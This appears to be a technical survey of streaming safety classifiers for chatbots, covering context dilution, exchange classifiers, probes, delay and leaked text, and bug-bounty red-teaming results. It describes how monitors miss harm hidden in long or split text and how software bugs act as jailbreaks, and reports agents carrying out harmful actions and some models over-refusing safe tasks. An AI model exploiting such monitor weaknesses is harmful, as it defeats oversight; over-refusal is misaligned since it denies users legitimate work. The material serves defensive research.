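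Most of the agents did badly. The general-purpose open-weight and flagship models carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of tasks, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, the range fell to 1.1% to 22.0%. Five configurations of proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI carried out the harmful action in at most 3.6% of tasks, but they completed only 24.2% to 83.6% of the safe twins, compared with 91.8% to 99.6% for the general-purpose models. Some of their caution therefore blocked harmless work, as a classifier does when it stops a safe list.

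Of the harmful actions that models with reasoning carried out, 81% to 89% were ones they had answered "stop" to when asked about them separately. A guard may avoid that failure because it has no booking to finish. Adding a general instruction to look for anything that would make the action unsafe lowered one model's rate of harm by about 22 percentage points, far less than naming the danger did. An operator whose guard accepts written policies might therefore do better to describe the combination, for instance "facts that together show where a private person will be alone", than to ask for general vigilance.

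Privacy research has found the same conflict between catching combinations and getting ordinary work done. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) divides sensitive facts among several AI agents so that no agent can reveal the secret alone. In one defence, each agent reasons about what a questioner might be trying to learn. In another, the agents consult one another before they respond. The first defence reduced leaks but harmed legitimate work more than the second. Consultation gave a better balance between preventing leaks and allowing legitimate work, presumably because the agents could take account of what the others knew.

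A user can also spread the items over several messages, so that no answer contains the full list. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, calls a disclosure that emerges only from two or more responses "composition" and says it is the outcome "least addressed by per-step controls". Adding up a score for each message doesn't solve the problem. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a running total of this kind on 6,000 conversations and found that it flagged a larger share of clean conversations (15.1%) than of successful attacks (12.1%).

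Reading related messages together works better. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that stores requests, groups those with similar content and, in rare cases, sends a suspicious conversation and its most relevant groups to a second model. In a test with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, it caught 85.0% of the harmful conversations while flagging 4.30% of the harmless ones. A standard monitor had to flag 9.01% of the harmless ones to catch as many. Each monitor therefore caught about 231 harmful conversations, but the new one raised about 1,170 false alarms and the standard one about 2,450. The improvement is large, but with this many false alarms a service could use either monitor only to choose conversations for review, not to cut them off.

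A similar test for lists wouldn't be hard to build. Each group could contain four short lists like those with the names and diagnoses, with every item appearing once in a safe list and once in a harmful one. A guard that scores items separately and takes the highest score or the sum can get at most three of the four right, so a score above 75% would show that it was judging the items in combination. Adding sentences like the one about Anna Reid and the leaflets would show whether it also links each diagnosis to the right person.

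## How much surrounding text the classifier should see

Suppose a user asks which house on Mill Lane belongs to Maria Lopez, and the chatbot replies, "The one with the green door." A classifier that sees only the reply has no basis for flagging it. Suppose instead that the chatbot writes a 2,000-word history of Mill Lane and mentions halfway through that Maria Lopez lives at number 14. A classifier that sees the whole history may give that sentence too little weight because so much of the surrounding text is harmless, a problem called context dilution.

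Adding the prompt would help with the reply about the green door, but the classifier can then learn to base its verdict mostly on the prompt rather than the reply.

### Reading the answer with its prompt

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and the answer classifier didn't receive the prompt. In later tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that this arrangement could miss harm spread over several segments of a longer text, and harm disguised in wording that made sense only alongside the prompt.

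They replaced the two guards with an exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with the prompt it replies to. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the chatbot writes, each time in the context of the full conversation. It stores earlier calculations so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again for every batch. The team used its existing prompt guard, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it answers as well, without training it specially for this job.

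To compare the two systems, the team asked people to find universal jailbreaks for eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack got answers to more than five of the questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| | Separate guards | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 |
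| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | 1.87 | 0.88 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Hours needed to find such an attack | 27 on average | 100 |
| Share of ordinary traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100% | 150% |

The exchange classifier had less than half the rate of vulnerabilities, without refusing more ordinary traffic. But its rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. If the systems were equally robust, chance would give the exchange classifier at least this large an advantage about a quarter of the time. Two later Anthropic systems that also read prompts and answers together had similarly low rates, with five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts and one in 198,000. These results make it more likely that the improvement is real, although the later systems also differed from the original in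 other ways.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. The exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4, while the separate guards protected Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the guard. The difference in guard size seems more serious. The old guard for answers was a smaller model than Haiku, so the new system changed both what the guard read and how capable it was. The larger model accounts for the 50% increase in computation, which a later cascade of guards more than eliminated, and it may account for some of the extra robustness. Running the Haiku guard on answers without their prompts would separate the two effects.

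### When the prompt replaces the answer

Lenin and colleagues also gave HaloGuard 2.0 the prompt, and found that their first version relied on it too much. They tested it on 332 pairs of answers to the same prompt, where one answer becomes harmful partway through and the other stays safe. For example, two replies to a question about where Maria Lopez lives might both start by discussing her privacy, but only one goes on to give her address.

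The guard correctly flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. In the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

The guard never flagged only the safe answer in a pair. Lenin and colleagues take this as evidence that it was judging the prompt, because a guard that read the answers badly would sometimes get a pair backwards. Their explanation fits the large majority of pairs, in which the guard gave both answers the same verdict. In about 46 pairs, however, it flagged only the harmful answer, which it could not have done using the prompt alone. The guard could therefore recognise harm in an answer, but the prompt usually determined its verdict.

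Only 2.2% of the unsafe answers in the first training set had any safe text before the harm, so a guard could classify an answer from its opening, and the rest of the answer would rarely change the correct verdict.

More safe examples didn't solve the problem. In one experiment, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding unsafe answers to match. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points. The guard seemed to have learned that whole topics were safe, so it was still classifying the subject rather than the answer.

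HaloGuard's second training phase uses a corrective set of 106,043 answers in matched safe and unsafe pairs. To build it, the researchers started from the first guard's mistakes, removed those caused by wrong benchmark labels or policy differences, and sorted the rest into types. A language model wrote new pairs for each type, and a separate judge model checked both labels in each pair.

The same language model also had to write both answers in a pair. In an early version of the set, different models wrote the two answers. The share of test pairs the guard handled correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on the six benchmarks improved by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think the guard had partly learned to recognise which model wrote the text. A matched-pair test can therefore be misleading if the safe and unsafe answers differ in style.

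### Averaging two guards

The team fine-tuned a copy of the first guard on the corrective set alone. The copy relied less on the prompt, but its scores were closer together, so no single threshold separated safe from unsafe answers as well as before. In an early round, the copy's average F1 was 69.1, compared with 72.8 for the original. A new guard trained on both sets together scored 70.7.

Averaging the two guards' weights, the learned numbers inside each network, worked. If a weight is 0.2 in the original and 0.6 in the corrected copy, it becomes 0.4 in the released guard. The result is one network of the usual size, so it takes no more compute to run. Averaging the two guards' scores instead would require running both.

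The released guard has an average F1 of 83.6, up from 72.8 for the original. Across the six benchmarks, false positives fell from 1,465 to 912, and the share of harmful answers missed fell from 30.2% to 19.5%. F1 rose most on XSTest (17.4 points) and WildGuardTest (13.0 points). Both consist mostly of safe answers, many of them to prompts that sound harmful. A guard that judged the prompt rather than the answer would wrongly flag these, so the gains suggest that the correction worked as intended.

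The improvement was uneven, though. On WildGuardTest, the released guard misses 30.1% of harmful answers, slightly more than the original's 28.7%. Averaging also brought back part of the original's weakness at detecting harm that starts partway through an answer. Lenin and colleagues don't report how many matched pairs the released guard handles correctly, which would be the most direct measure of whether it still relies too much on the prompt.

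Anthropic's exchange classifier could have the same weakness, since it is a prompt guard that also reads answers. The red-teaming results don't show whether it does, because blocking a harmful prompt counts as a successful defence even if the guard would have misjudged the answer. Judging the prompt may be good enough for weapons questions that a service wants to block anyway, but it works poorly for a question like the one about Maria Lopez, which has a good, safe answer.

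### How averages hide a short passage

Suppose a guard scores every token of a 2,000-token answer. Twenty tokens contain a private address and score 0.95, and the other 1,980 score 0.02. The mean is

$$\frac{20 \times 0.95 + 1{,}980 \times 0.02}{2{,}000} \approx 0.03.$$

A safe answer in which every token scored 0.04 would have a higher mean. If the guard instead takes the mean of each run of 20 tokens and keeps the highest, the answer with the address scores 0.95. The next table shows how the two measures change when the same 20 tokens appear in texts of different lengths.

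| Tokens in the text | Mean of all tokens | Highest 20-token mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

In this example, the guard detects the address at every length, but the average hides it. An operator can fix that by changing the rule that combines the scores. But if the guard itself becomes less accurate on long inputs, the 20 tokens will no longer score 0.95, and even the highest 20-token mean will be too low.

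*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives examples of both problems. They built probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, but the tests also included very long ones, made by combining a short request with large amounts of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The last three rows of the table are for language models instructed to classify the prompt.

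| Guard | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, weighted mean of all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token mean | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe using highest single-token scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
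| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence of dilution by averaging. Both linear probes were trained the same way and differed only in how their scores were combined. The overall mean missed nearly every long attack, while the highest moving average missed fewer than 2%. The activations therefore still contained signs of an attack, even in very long prompts.

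Taking the highest value has the opposite weakness, because a 900,000-token prompt gives a guard 900,000 chances to produce a misleading spike. One probe that used single-token scores, adding the highest from each of 20 separate scorers, flagged most of the harmless long prompts. Other versions that used single-token scores flagged between 1.9% and 44.0% of them. Ten-token windows were a good compromise because they limited the effect of one odd token without letting the rest of the prompt dilute a window's score.

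An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked. It missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, but its training cost 22 times as much. The windowed probe did almost as well without training on long prompts.

Flash Lite has the other problem: it missed 55% of the long attacks but only 11% of the short ones. It reads the whole prompt and writes a verdict, so the gap doesn't come from an outside rule averaging its scores. Flash and Pro did slightly better on the long attacks than on the short ones. The two sets used different requests, so a small difference means little, but long inputs don't weaken every model.

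These tests used prompts rather than answers, and few chatbot answers are close to 900,000 tokens long. The results are relevant to checking answers mainly because an exchange classifier also has to read the prompt, and a user may have pasted in a whole book or codebase.

### When the guard itself gets worse

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested lengths closer to ordinary use. It surrounded short prompts and answers from 17 safety benchmarks with Wikipedia passages to make texts of 256 to 32,768 words. It tested 15 guards, counting the strict and loose settings of the same guard separately. On average, the guards caught 76.0% of the unsafe texts at the shortest length and 25.1% at the longest.

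This fall could come from dilution by harmless text or from length alone. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues made a second set of texts that were just as long but contained only the unsafe text, repeated. The share caught fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, a drop of 18 points compared with 51 in the main test, so dilution seems to cause most of the loss. However, the second test may understate the effect of length, because repeating a harmful text hundreds of times also gives the guard far more evidence of harm.

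As the texts got longer, the share of safe texts that the guards recognised fell by only 1.3 points on average, so their mistakes were mostly unsafe texts that they labelled safe. The effect varied greatly between guards, as the shares of unsafe texts caught by five of them show.

| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
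| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 84.6% | 79.8% | 68.7% | 18.4% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

For an answer of about 1,000 words, dilution is a minor problem with Qwen3Guard-Gen and a serious one with Llama Guard 4. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen are almost equally good on short texts, so a short benchmark would give an operator no warning of the difference. (WildGuard's figure at the greatest length is partly a formatting failure. About 40% of its outputs there weren't valid verdicts, and Chen and colleagues counted those as wrong.)

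The cause seems to be a kind of averaging. Language models use attention, which combines information from earlier tokens using weights that add up to 1, so added harmless text takes some of the weight away from the harmful passage. In six guards that Chen and colleagues examined, the harmful passage's share of attention at the moment of the verdict fell by a factor of three to five as the texts became 128 times longer. That drop is much smaller than a plain average would produce, but it was still enough to change the verdict.

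Chen and colleagues checked this by hiding parts of the long texts from the six guards. The guards caught 47.8% of the unsafe texts with everything visible and 70.2% when they could attend only to the harmful passage. With an equal amount of random filler visible instead, they caught 24.0%, so shortening the input helps only if the harmful passage remains in it.

Filler on the same topic as the harmful text hid it slightly less well than random filler. Guards' accuracy also fell by 33 to 41 points between the shortest and longest versions when the filler was conversation, computer code or Chinese text. *Classifier Context Rot*, a study of monitors for coding agents, likewise found that leading AI models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 harmless tokens, and that checking more often could help.

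Frequent checks should help a streaming guard too, because it first reads a harmful sentence before the chatbot has written the text that follows. In the history of Mill Lane, a guard that checks each sentence has only the first 1,000 words around the address, while a guard that checks the whole response has all 2,000. But the earlier text can still make the harm harder to catch. In LongGuard, harm at the very end of an answer was no easier to catch than harm in the middle, and guards did best when the harm came at the start.

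### Short windows and whole exchanges

One remedy is to split a long text into pieces, judge each one separately and flag the text if any piece is unsafe. Chen and colleagues tested this on the same six guards. The table gives the guards' average F1 for unsafe texts, with and without splitting into 128-word pieces.

| Length of text in words | Whole text | 128-word pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 82.7 | 81.9 |
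| 1,024 | 73.8 | 79.9 |
| 4,096 | 59.8 | 79.8 |
| 32,768 | 40.2 | 77.4 |

Splitting the text into pieces made little difference for texts of 256 words but helped a lot from about 1,000 words upwards. The size of the pieces hardly mattered. For the longest texts, pieces of 64, 128, 256 and 512 words all gave an F1 between 76 and 78. Guards that already performed well on long texts gained much less than these averages suggest.

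The test favours short pieces in two ways. Chen and colleagues removed every Wikipedia passage that at least one of several guards flagged as unsafe, so the filler was unlikely to set off false alarms. Real answers aren't filtered this way, and a text of 32,768 words contains 256 pieces, each of which could wrongly trigger a flag. The harmful texts also came from benchmarks of short examples, so most were recognisable without the filler around them. The test therefore can't measure what a guard misses when a name falls in one piece and a diagnosis in another.

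In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) found that very small units can cause false alarms. They asked three general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to find toxic, offensive or hateful sentences, either one at a time or in numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens. When Llama 3 judged single sentences from a collection of online comments, it caught 98% of the toxic ones, but it labelled 37% of all the sentences toxic when only 11% were.

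When the model was given lists instead of single sentences, it estimated the number of harmful sentences more realistically but missed more of the harmful ones, especially in longer lists. For two of the three datasets, lists gave slightly better overall results than single sentences when only 5% to 10% of the sentences were harmful. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps the model estimate how common harmful sentences are, but not identify which ones they are. The sentences in each list were unrelated, whereas neighbouring sentences in a real answer help to explain one another, so this experiment probably understates the value of a moderate amount of context.

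HaloGuard was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, so it scores a longer answer in two windows, one at the beginning and one at the end, and takes the higher score wherever they overlap. Together, the windows cover roughly twice the training length. They miss the middle of a finished answer much longer than that, so an operator would need to add more windows to cover it.

An operator can also combine short pieces with a reading of the whole text. In Chen and colleagues' full method, the guard first judges the whole text and keeps the verdict if it is "unsafe". Otherwise, the system may cut the text into pieces and check again, depending on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or an answer. Across five benchmarks, this raised the six guards' average score from 61.8 to 83.6. Using pieces of one fixed size raised it to 82.2, so the full method added little. The first reading should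 help more in practice than in these tests, because real answers include accusations that are denied in a later sentence and lists that are harmful only in combination.

While an answer streams, the guard could reasonably check a short recent window often and the whole exchange less often. The short window needs the user's latest request, or the guard will miss replies that depend on it, like "The one with the green door." It doesn't need every document the user pasted in, since those could dilute the answer from the start. But including the request in every window makes it a large share of what the guard reads, which gives the guard repeated chances to judge the request instead of the reply. The operator should therefore test the short window on matched pairs as well as on long texts.

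## Delay, leaked text and computing cost

Suppose a guard takes 200 milliseconds to return a verdict and the chatbot writes 80 tokens a second. The guard flags "Her home address is 14", but by the time the flag arrives, the chatbot has written another 16 tokens, or about 12 English words. If the service shows each token immediately, the user will have seen "Mill Lane, Ashford".

The service has three ways to handle this. It can show text at once and run the guard in parallel, which adds no delay but lets the user see some text before the guard has checked it. It can hold each piece of text and pause the chatbot until the guard clears that piece. Or it can hold each piece while the chatbot writes the next one, so the display runs one piece behind. The second and third options keep unchecked text off the screen, but the user waits for different lengths of time.

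OpenAI suggests parallel checks for low-risk applications where speed matters, but warns that rule-breaking text "may briefly appear". Microsoft suggests its parallel mode for internal developer tools and creative writing, and its default mode, which holds text, for public chatbots in regulated industries.

### How much text gets through

The 16 tokens in the example are a best case, because the guard started its check as soon as "14" arrived. Harm can also begin just after a check has started. If the guard runs one check at a time, the new text has to wait for the next one. Let $w$ be the number of tokens between scheduled checks, $v$ the chatbot's speed and $d$ the time a check takes. If the service shows text at once, the user can see up to

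$$\max(w, vd) + vd$$

tokens of harmful text before the stream stops. The next table gives this figure for the 200-millisecond guard, assuming that it recognises the harm in the first check that includes it.

| Scheduled checks | 20 tokens a second | 80 tokens a second | 320 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| Every 10 tokens | 14 | 32 | 128 |
| Every 200 tokens | 204 | 216 | 264 |

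At 80 tokens a second, checking every token instead of every ten has no benefit with this guard, because the chatbot writes 16 tokens during each check. To benefit fully from token-level scoring, a service that shows text immediately needs a guard that scores a token in about the time the chatbot takes to write one (12.5 milliseconds here).

### Running one piece behind

Yu and colleagues simulated the delay SentGuard would add to answers it doesn't stop by replaying stored answers at five speeds. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 short pieces, and the average check took 36 milliseconds.

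If the chatbot pauses for each of the 16 checks, which take 36 milliseconds each, the delays add up to 576 milliseconds at any writing speed. If it keeps writing during the checks, the answer finishes only 36 milliseconds late at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second, because only the last check runs after the writing has ended. Even at 160 tokens a second, a ten-token piece takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, so each earlier check ends before the next piece is ready.

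At 320 tokens a second, the chatbot writes a ten-token piece in about 31 milliseconds, but each check takes about 36, so it delays the next check by about 5 milliseconds. Fifteen of these delays plus the final check add up to about 107 milliseconds, close to the 102.5 that Yu and colleagues report. The delays begin at about 278 tokens a second, when a piece takes as long to write as to check.

For an answer that takes two seconds to write at 80 tokens a second, pausing the chatbot for each check adds 29% to the total time. Letting it continue while the classifier runs one piece behind adds less than 2%, which is a strong argument for doing so. A single check of the complete answer would also add only 36 milliseconds, but the user would see nothing for two seconds if the service held the text until then.

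These figures measure how late the answer finishes, not how late it starts. At 80 tokens a second, the first ten-token piece takes 125 milliseconds to write and 36 to check, so the first words appear after 161 milliseconds instead of 12.5. At 20 tokens a second, they appear after 536 milliseconds instead of 50. Holding text therefore delays the first words most when the chatbot is slow, even though the guard easily keeps up.

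With larger pieces, a slower guard can finish checking one piece while the model generates the next. At 80 tokens a second, a 16-token piece takes 200 milliseconds to generate, so a 200-millisecond check keeps up, and the first words appear after 400 milliseconds. With a 200-token piece, they would appear after 2.7 seconds, which may be why NVIDIA's toolkit shows text before checking it by default.

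The simulation also leaves out many problems that can occur on a busy server. It uses an average time for each check, but users notice the slow ones. If one check took 300 milliseconds, the piece of text being checked would appear 264 milliseconds later than usual, and the user would see the text pause.

### Stopping in time

A guard can score well at blocking harmful answers and still stop some of them too late. Sharma and colleagues tested for this with the improved version of their Constitutional Classifiers. The system blocked 96.7% of about 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts. When the output guard had blocked an output, they cut the text at the first token whose score exceeded the threshold. A language model then compared the remaining text with the answer of a model that had no safety training.

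It judged 117 of the shortened outputs harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts. A test on complete outputs would have counted all 117 as successes. The system failed to block about 330 outputs at all, though some of those may have been harmless.

The 1.17% figure understates how often the output guard was late, because the 10,000 attempts include attempts that the prompt guard blocked before the model produced any output. The figure also depends on the kind of harm. The test covered chemical weapons, where a few words seldom give much help, whereas five tokens can be enough to leak an address.

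Cutting the text at the flagged token also assumes that the service stops there. In the bug bounty for an earlier version, the software flaw let through up to 128 more tokens after a flag, which is about 96 English words, or 1.6 seconds of text at 80 tokens a second.

Testing the classifier alone could not have found this error, because the classifier's scores were right. The truncation test would have missed it too, because that test cut the stored text at exactly the right place. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks and that companies need to test the whole system.

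An operator can measure the real leak without using any harmful text. The operator sets the guard to treat a harmless phrase, such as "purple umbrella", as forbidden, and a tester asks the chatbot to write a story that contains it. The tester then counts the characters that reach the screen after the phrase. This count includes text leaked because of delays in the guard, the servers and the network. The operator should repeat the test when the service is busy and after every software update.

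### Text already on the screen

When a guard stops an answer partway through, the application has to deal with the text it has already shown. In Microsoft's parallel mode, the filter's messages identify which characters they cover, so an application can remove the right passage. They also mark the point up to which the filter has checked all the text. An application could show text only up to that point, but it would lose the speed that is the reason for using the mode.

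Removing text keeps it from anyone who opens the conversation later, though it can't undo what the user has already read. Removal can also keep the text out of the conversation history, which the chatbot takes as input for each new reply.

Anthropic's API leaves much of this to developers. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, a stopped answer arrives as partial text with a code that marks it as a refusal, and the server reports a successful response rather than an error. An application that doesn't check for the code could therefore leave part of an answer on the screen as if it were complete. The developer must also remove or rephrase the message that led to the refusal, or the guard will keep refusing.

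Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial text, but it also describes an option in which a second model takes over after a refusal. If the answer is streaming, the second model continues from what the first one wrote, and the application keeps everything it has received. Otherwise, the second model starts again without seeing the partial text, and the user never sees it either.

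Having a second model continue the answer makes sense if the guard stopped the first model before anything harmful appeared. If the guard acted late, the leaked text stays on the screen and becomes part of the second model's input. A developer who uses this option with streaming therefore relies on the guard to be early as well as accurate.

### What a check costs

The cost of scoring every token depends mostly on what kind of guard does it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. By their figures, it has 46 layers, each of which represents a token as 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results, which takes two operations per number:

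$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000.$$

A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 billion in total, which is about 21,000 times as many as the probe needs. By the same estimate, the 27-billion-parameter model itself uses 54 billion operations per token, so the separate guard adds about 15% and the probe adds less than a thousandth of 1%. An operator who can use a probe therefore has no computational reason to run it less often than once per token.

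HaloGuard 2.0 is a separate guard with 0.8 billion parameters, small enough to score every token with a reasonable amount of computing. Lenin and colleagues timed it on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. With 64 answers streaming at once, the guard took 23.7 milliseconds to score one new token in each. Dividing by 64 gives their reported 0.37 milliseconds per token.

They treat this as the figure that matters in deployment, which is right for computing cost but not for delay, because each token still waits 23.7 milliseconds for its score. At one token per step, the guard can keep up with a chatbot that writes up to about 42 tokens a second. At 80 tokens a second, it would have to read about two tokens per step.

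Checking a single answer on its own takes almost as long, at 22.2 milliseconds per token, because most of the time is spent starting many small operations on the processor. Lenin and colleagues expect that a standard way of grouping these operations, which they didn't use, would make checking single answers much faster. The time per token barely changed between 128 and 1,024 tokens into an answer, because most of the guard's layers carry forward a fixed-size summary.

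When a guard reads the prompt as well as the answer, the prompt can take far more computation. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai to estimate how much computation their classifiers need. Inputs averaged 19,323 tokens and answers 607, so about 97% of the text was input. A guard that stores its calculations processes the input once, and the choice of unit affects only how it handles the remaining 3%. A guard that started from the beginning of the input at each of 16 sentence ends would process more than 300,000 input tokens.

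Stopping an answer early saves some computation. Yu and colleagues found that SentGuard's early stops saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe answer, depending on the benchmark. On WildGuardTest, where the saving was largest, the guard needed only 4.7% of the answer. But the service has to check every answer and saves tokens only on the ones it stops. If one answer in a thousand were unsafe, saving 451 tokens on each would average less than half a token across all answers, so early stopping would offset little of the computation the guard uses.

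### A cascade that mixes units

In the final Constitutional Classifiers++ system, a probe runs all the time and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The combined score weights the probe's logit at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

The larger classifier's score can reverse the probe's result, but only if the two scores differ enough. Suppose the probe gives a logit of 2, an 88% chance of harm. If the classifier gives −3 (5%), the combined logit is −0.25, or 44%. If it gives −1 (27%), the combined logit is 0.65, or 66%. With a threshold of 50%, the system would let the output continue in the first case and stop it in the second, even though the classifier's own estimate was below 50% in both.

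Cunningham and colleagues keep the probe's score in the final decision because the two guards tend to make different mistakes. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the Haiku classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with those of a smaller language model. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two language models, and took less compute. By itself, the probe was nearly as good as the Haiku classifier at stopping attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it stop answers alone.

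The probe also greatly reduces the computation the cascade needs. An earlier version used a small language model for the first stage, which needed about a third as much computation as the second stage. The next table compares the two versions, where 1 is the computation needed to run the second stage on all traffic.

| First stage | Cost of first stage | Traffic sent to second stage | Total cost |
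|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 |
| Probe | Almost 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 |

In the earlier version, the first stage used about 77% of the compute because it had to process everything. Replacing it with a probe cut total compute by a factor of about eight, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

They also report a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with their first exchange classifier, which ran on all traffic. An updated second-stage classifier, which also ran more efficiently, had already cut compute by a factor of three, so the cascade and probe account for roughly a 13-fold reduction.

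The system refused 0.05% of requests in real traffic, a rate between those of the first exchange classifier and the older pair of separate guards. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so this isn't a false positive rate.

People then spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the system for rewards of up to $35,000. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found an attack that made the system answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

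This is the lowest rate of vulnerabilities among the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, but it rests on a single case. At the earlier cascade's rate of five in 569,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would find at most one vulnerability about half the time. The results are therefore good evidence that the saving didn't greatly reduce robustness, but weak evidence that the new system is more robust. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools, so finding none in the programme doesn't rule them out.

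The system uses several units of analysis. The probe produces a score at each token, smoothed over recent tokens, and the larger classifier evaluates the exchange so far when the probe triggers it. Anthropic can also review the whole conversation afterwards, using the self-assessment method it runs on finished replies.

An operator who copies this design must still decide what the user sees while the larger classifier checks the exchange. If the check takes 200 milliseconds and text keeps streaming at 80 tokens a second, another 16 tokens reach the screen. The service could instead pause the display only when the probe flags an exchange. If 5.5% of exchanges paused once for 200 milliseconds, the average delay would be 11 milliseconds per exchange, and most users would never notice a pause.
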